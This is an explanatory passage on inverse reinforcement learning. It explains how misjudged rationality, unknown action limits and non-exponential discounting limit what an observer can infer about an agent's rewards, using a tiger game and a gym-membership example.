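An observer needs only a reward function that leads to the right choices, not the exact one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from a standard model before the inference fails. The models it covers are perfect agents, softmax agents, and agents that maximize reward while acting as randomly as possible.

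The softmax rule depends only on β multiplied by the action values, so an observer who assumes half the correct β will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones. For the tiger player, these would be 20, −200 and −2. The error is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy.

The same error does harm if the observer has already fixed some of the rewards. Suppose it knows that the doors are worth 10 and −100 and wants to infer only the penalty for a growl. A player that opens a door 24% of the time at a lead of two may have a β of 1 and lose 1 per growl, or a β of 3 and lose 1.5 per growl. Behaviour at a lead of three distinguishes the two, because the first player still listens 31% of the time and the second only 1%.

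The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this can be catastrophic. If the rules allow only two growls, even a perfect tiger player opens a door at a lead of two. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will conclude that the player dislikes listening or is making a mistake.

Even a correct model of the agent is sometimes not enough to infer the best policy for it from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that this inference is generally impossible when the agent discounts non-exponentially. In its example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and later enjoy a benefit of 30. At either of the first two steps, the person can instead go home for a reward of 0.

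Suppose the person weights a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + d). At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

The observer can't recover the objective, as a small variation shows. A second person enjoys buying the membership (a reward of 1), dislikes exercise (a reward of −1) and gets no later benefit. For this person too, buying is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less. The two people therefore behave identically, and would even if they chose by the softmax rule. Yet by their own preferences at the start, the first should exercise and the second should go home.

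An exponential discounter couldn't cause this confusion, because its choice at the gym would reveal what it had wanted at the start. The observer could tell these two people apart by asking each to make a binding choice before buying the membership, because only the first would commit to exercising.
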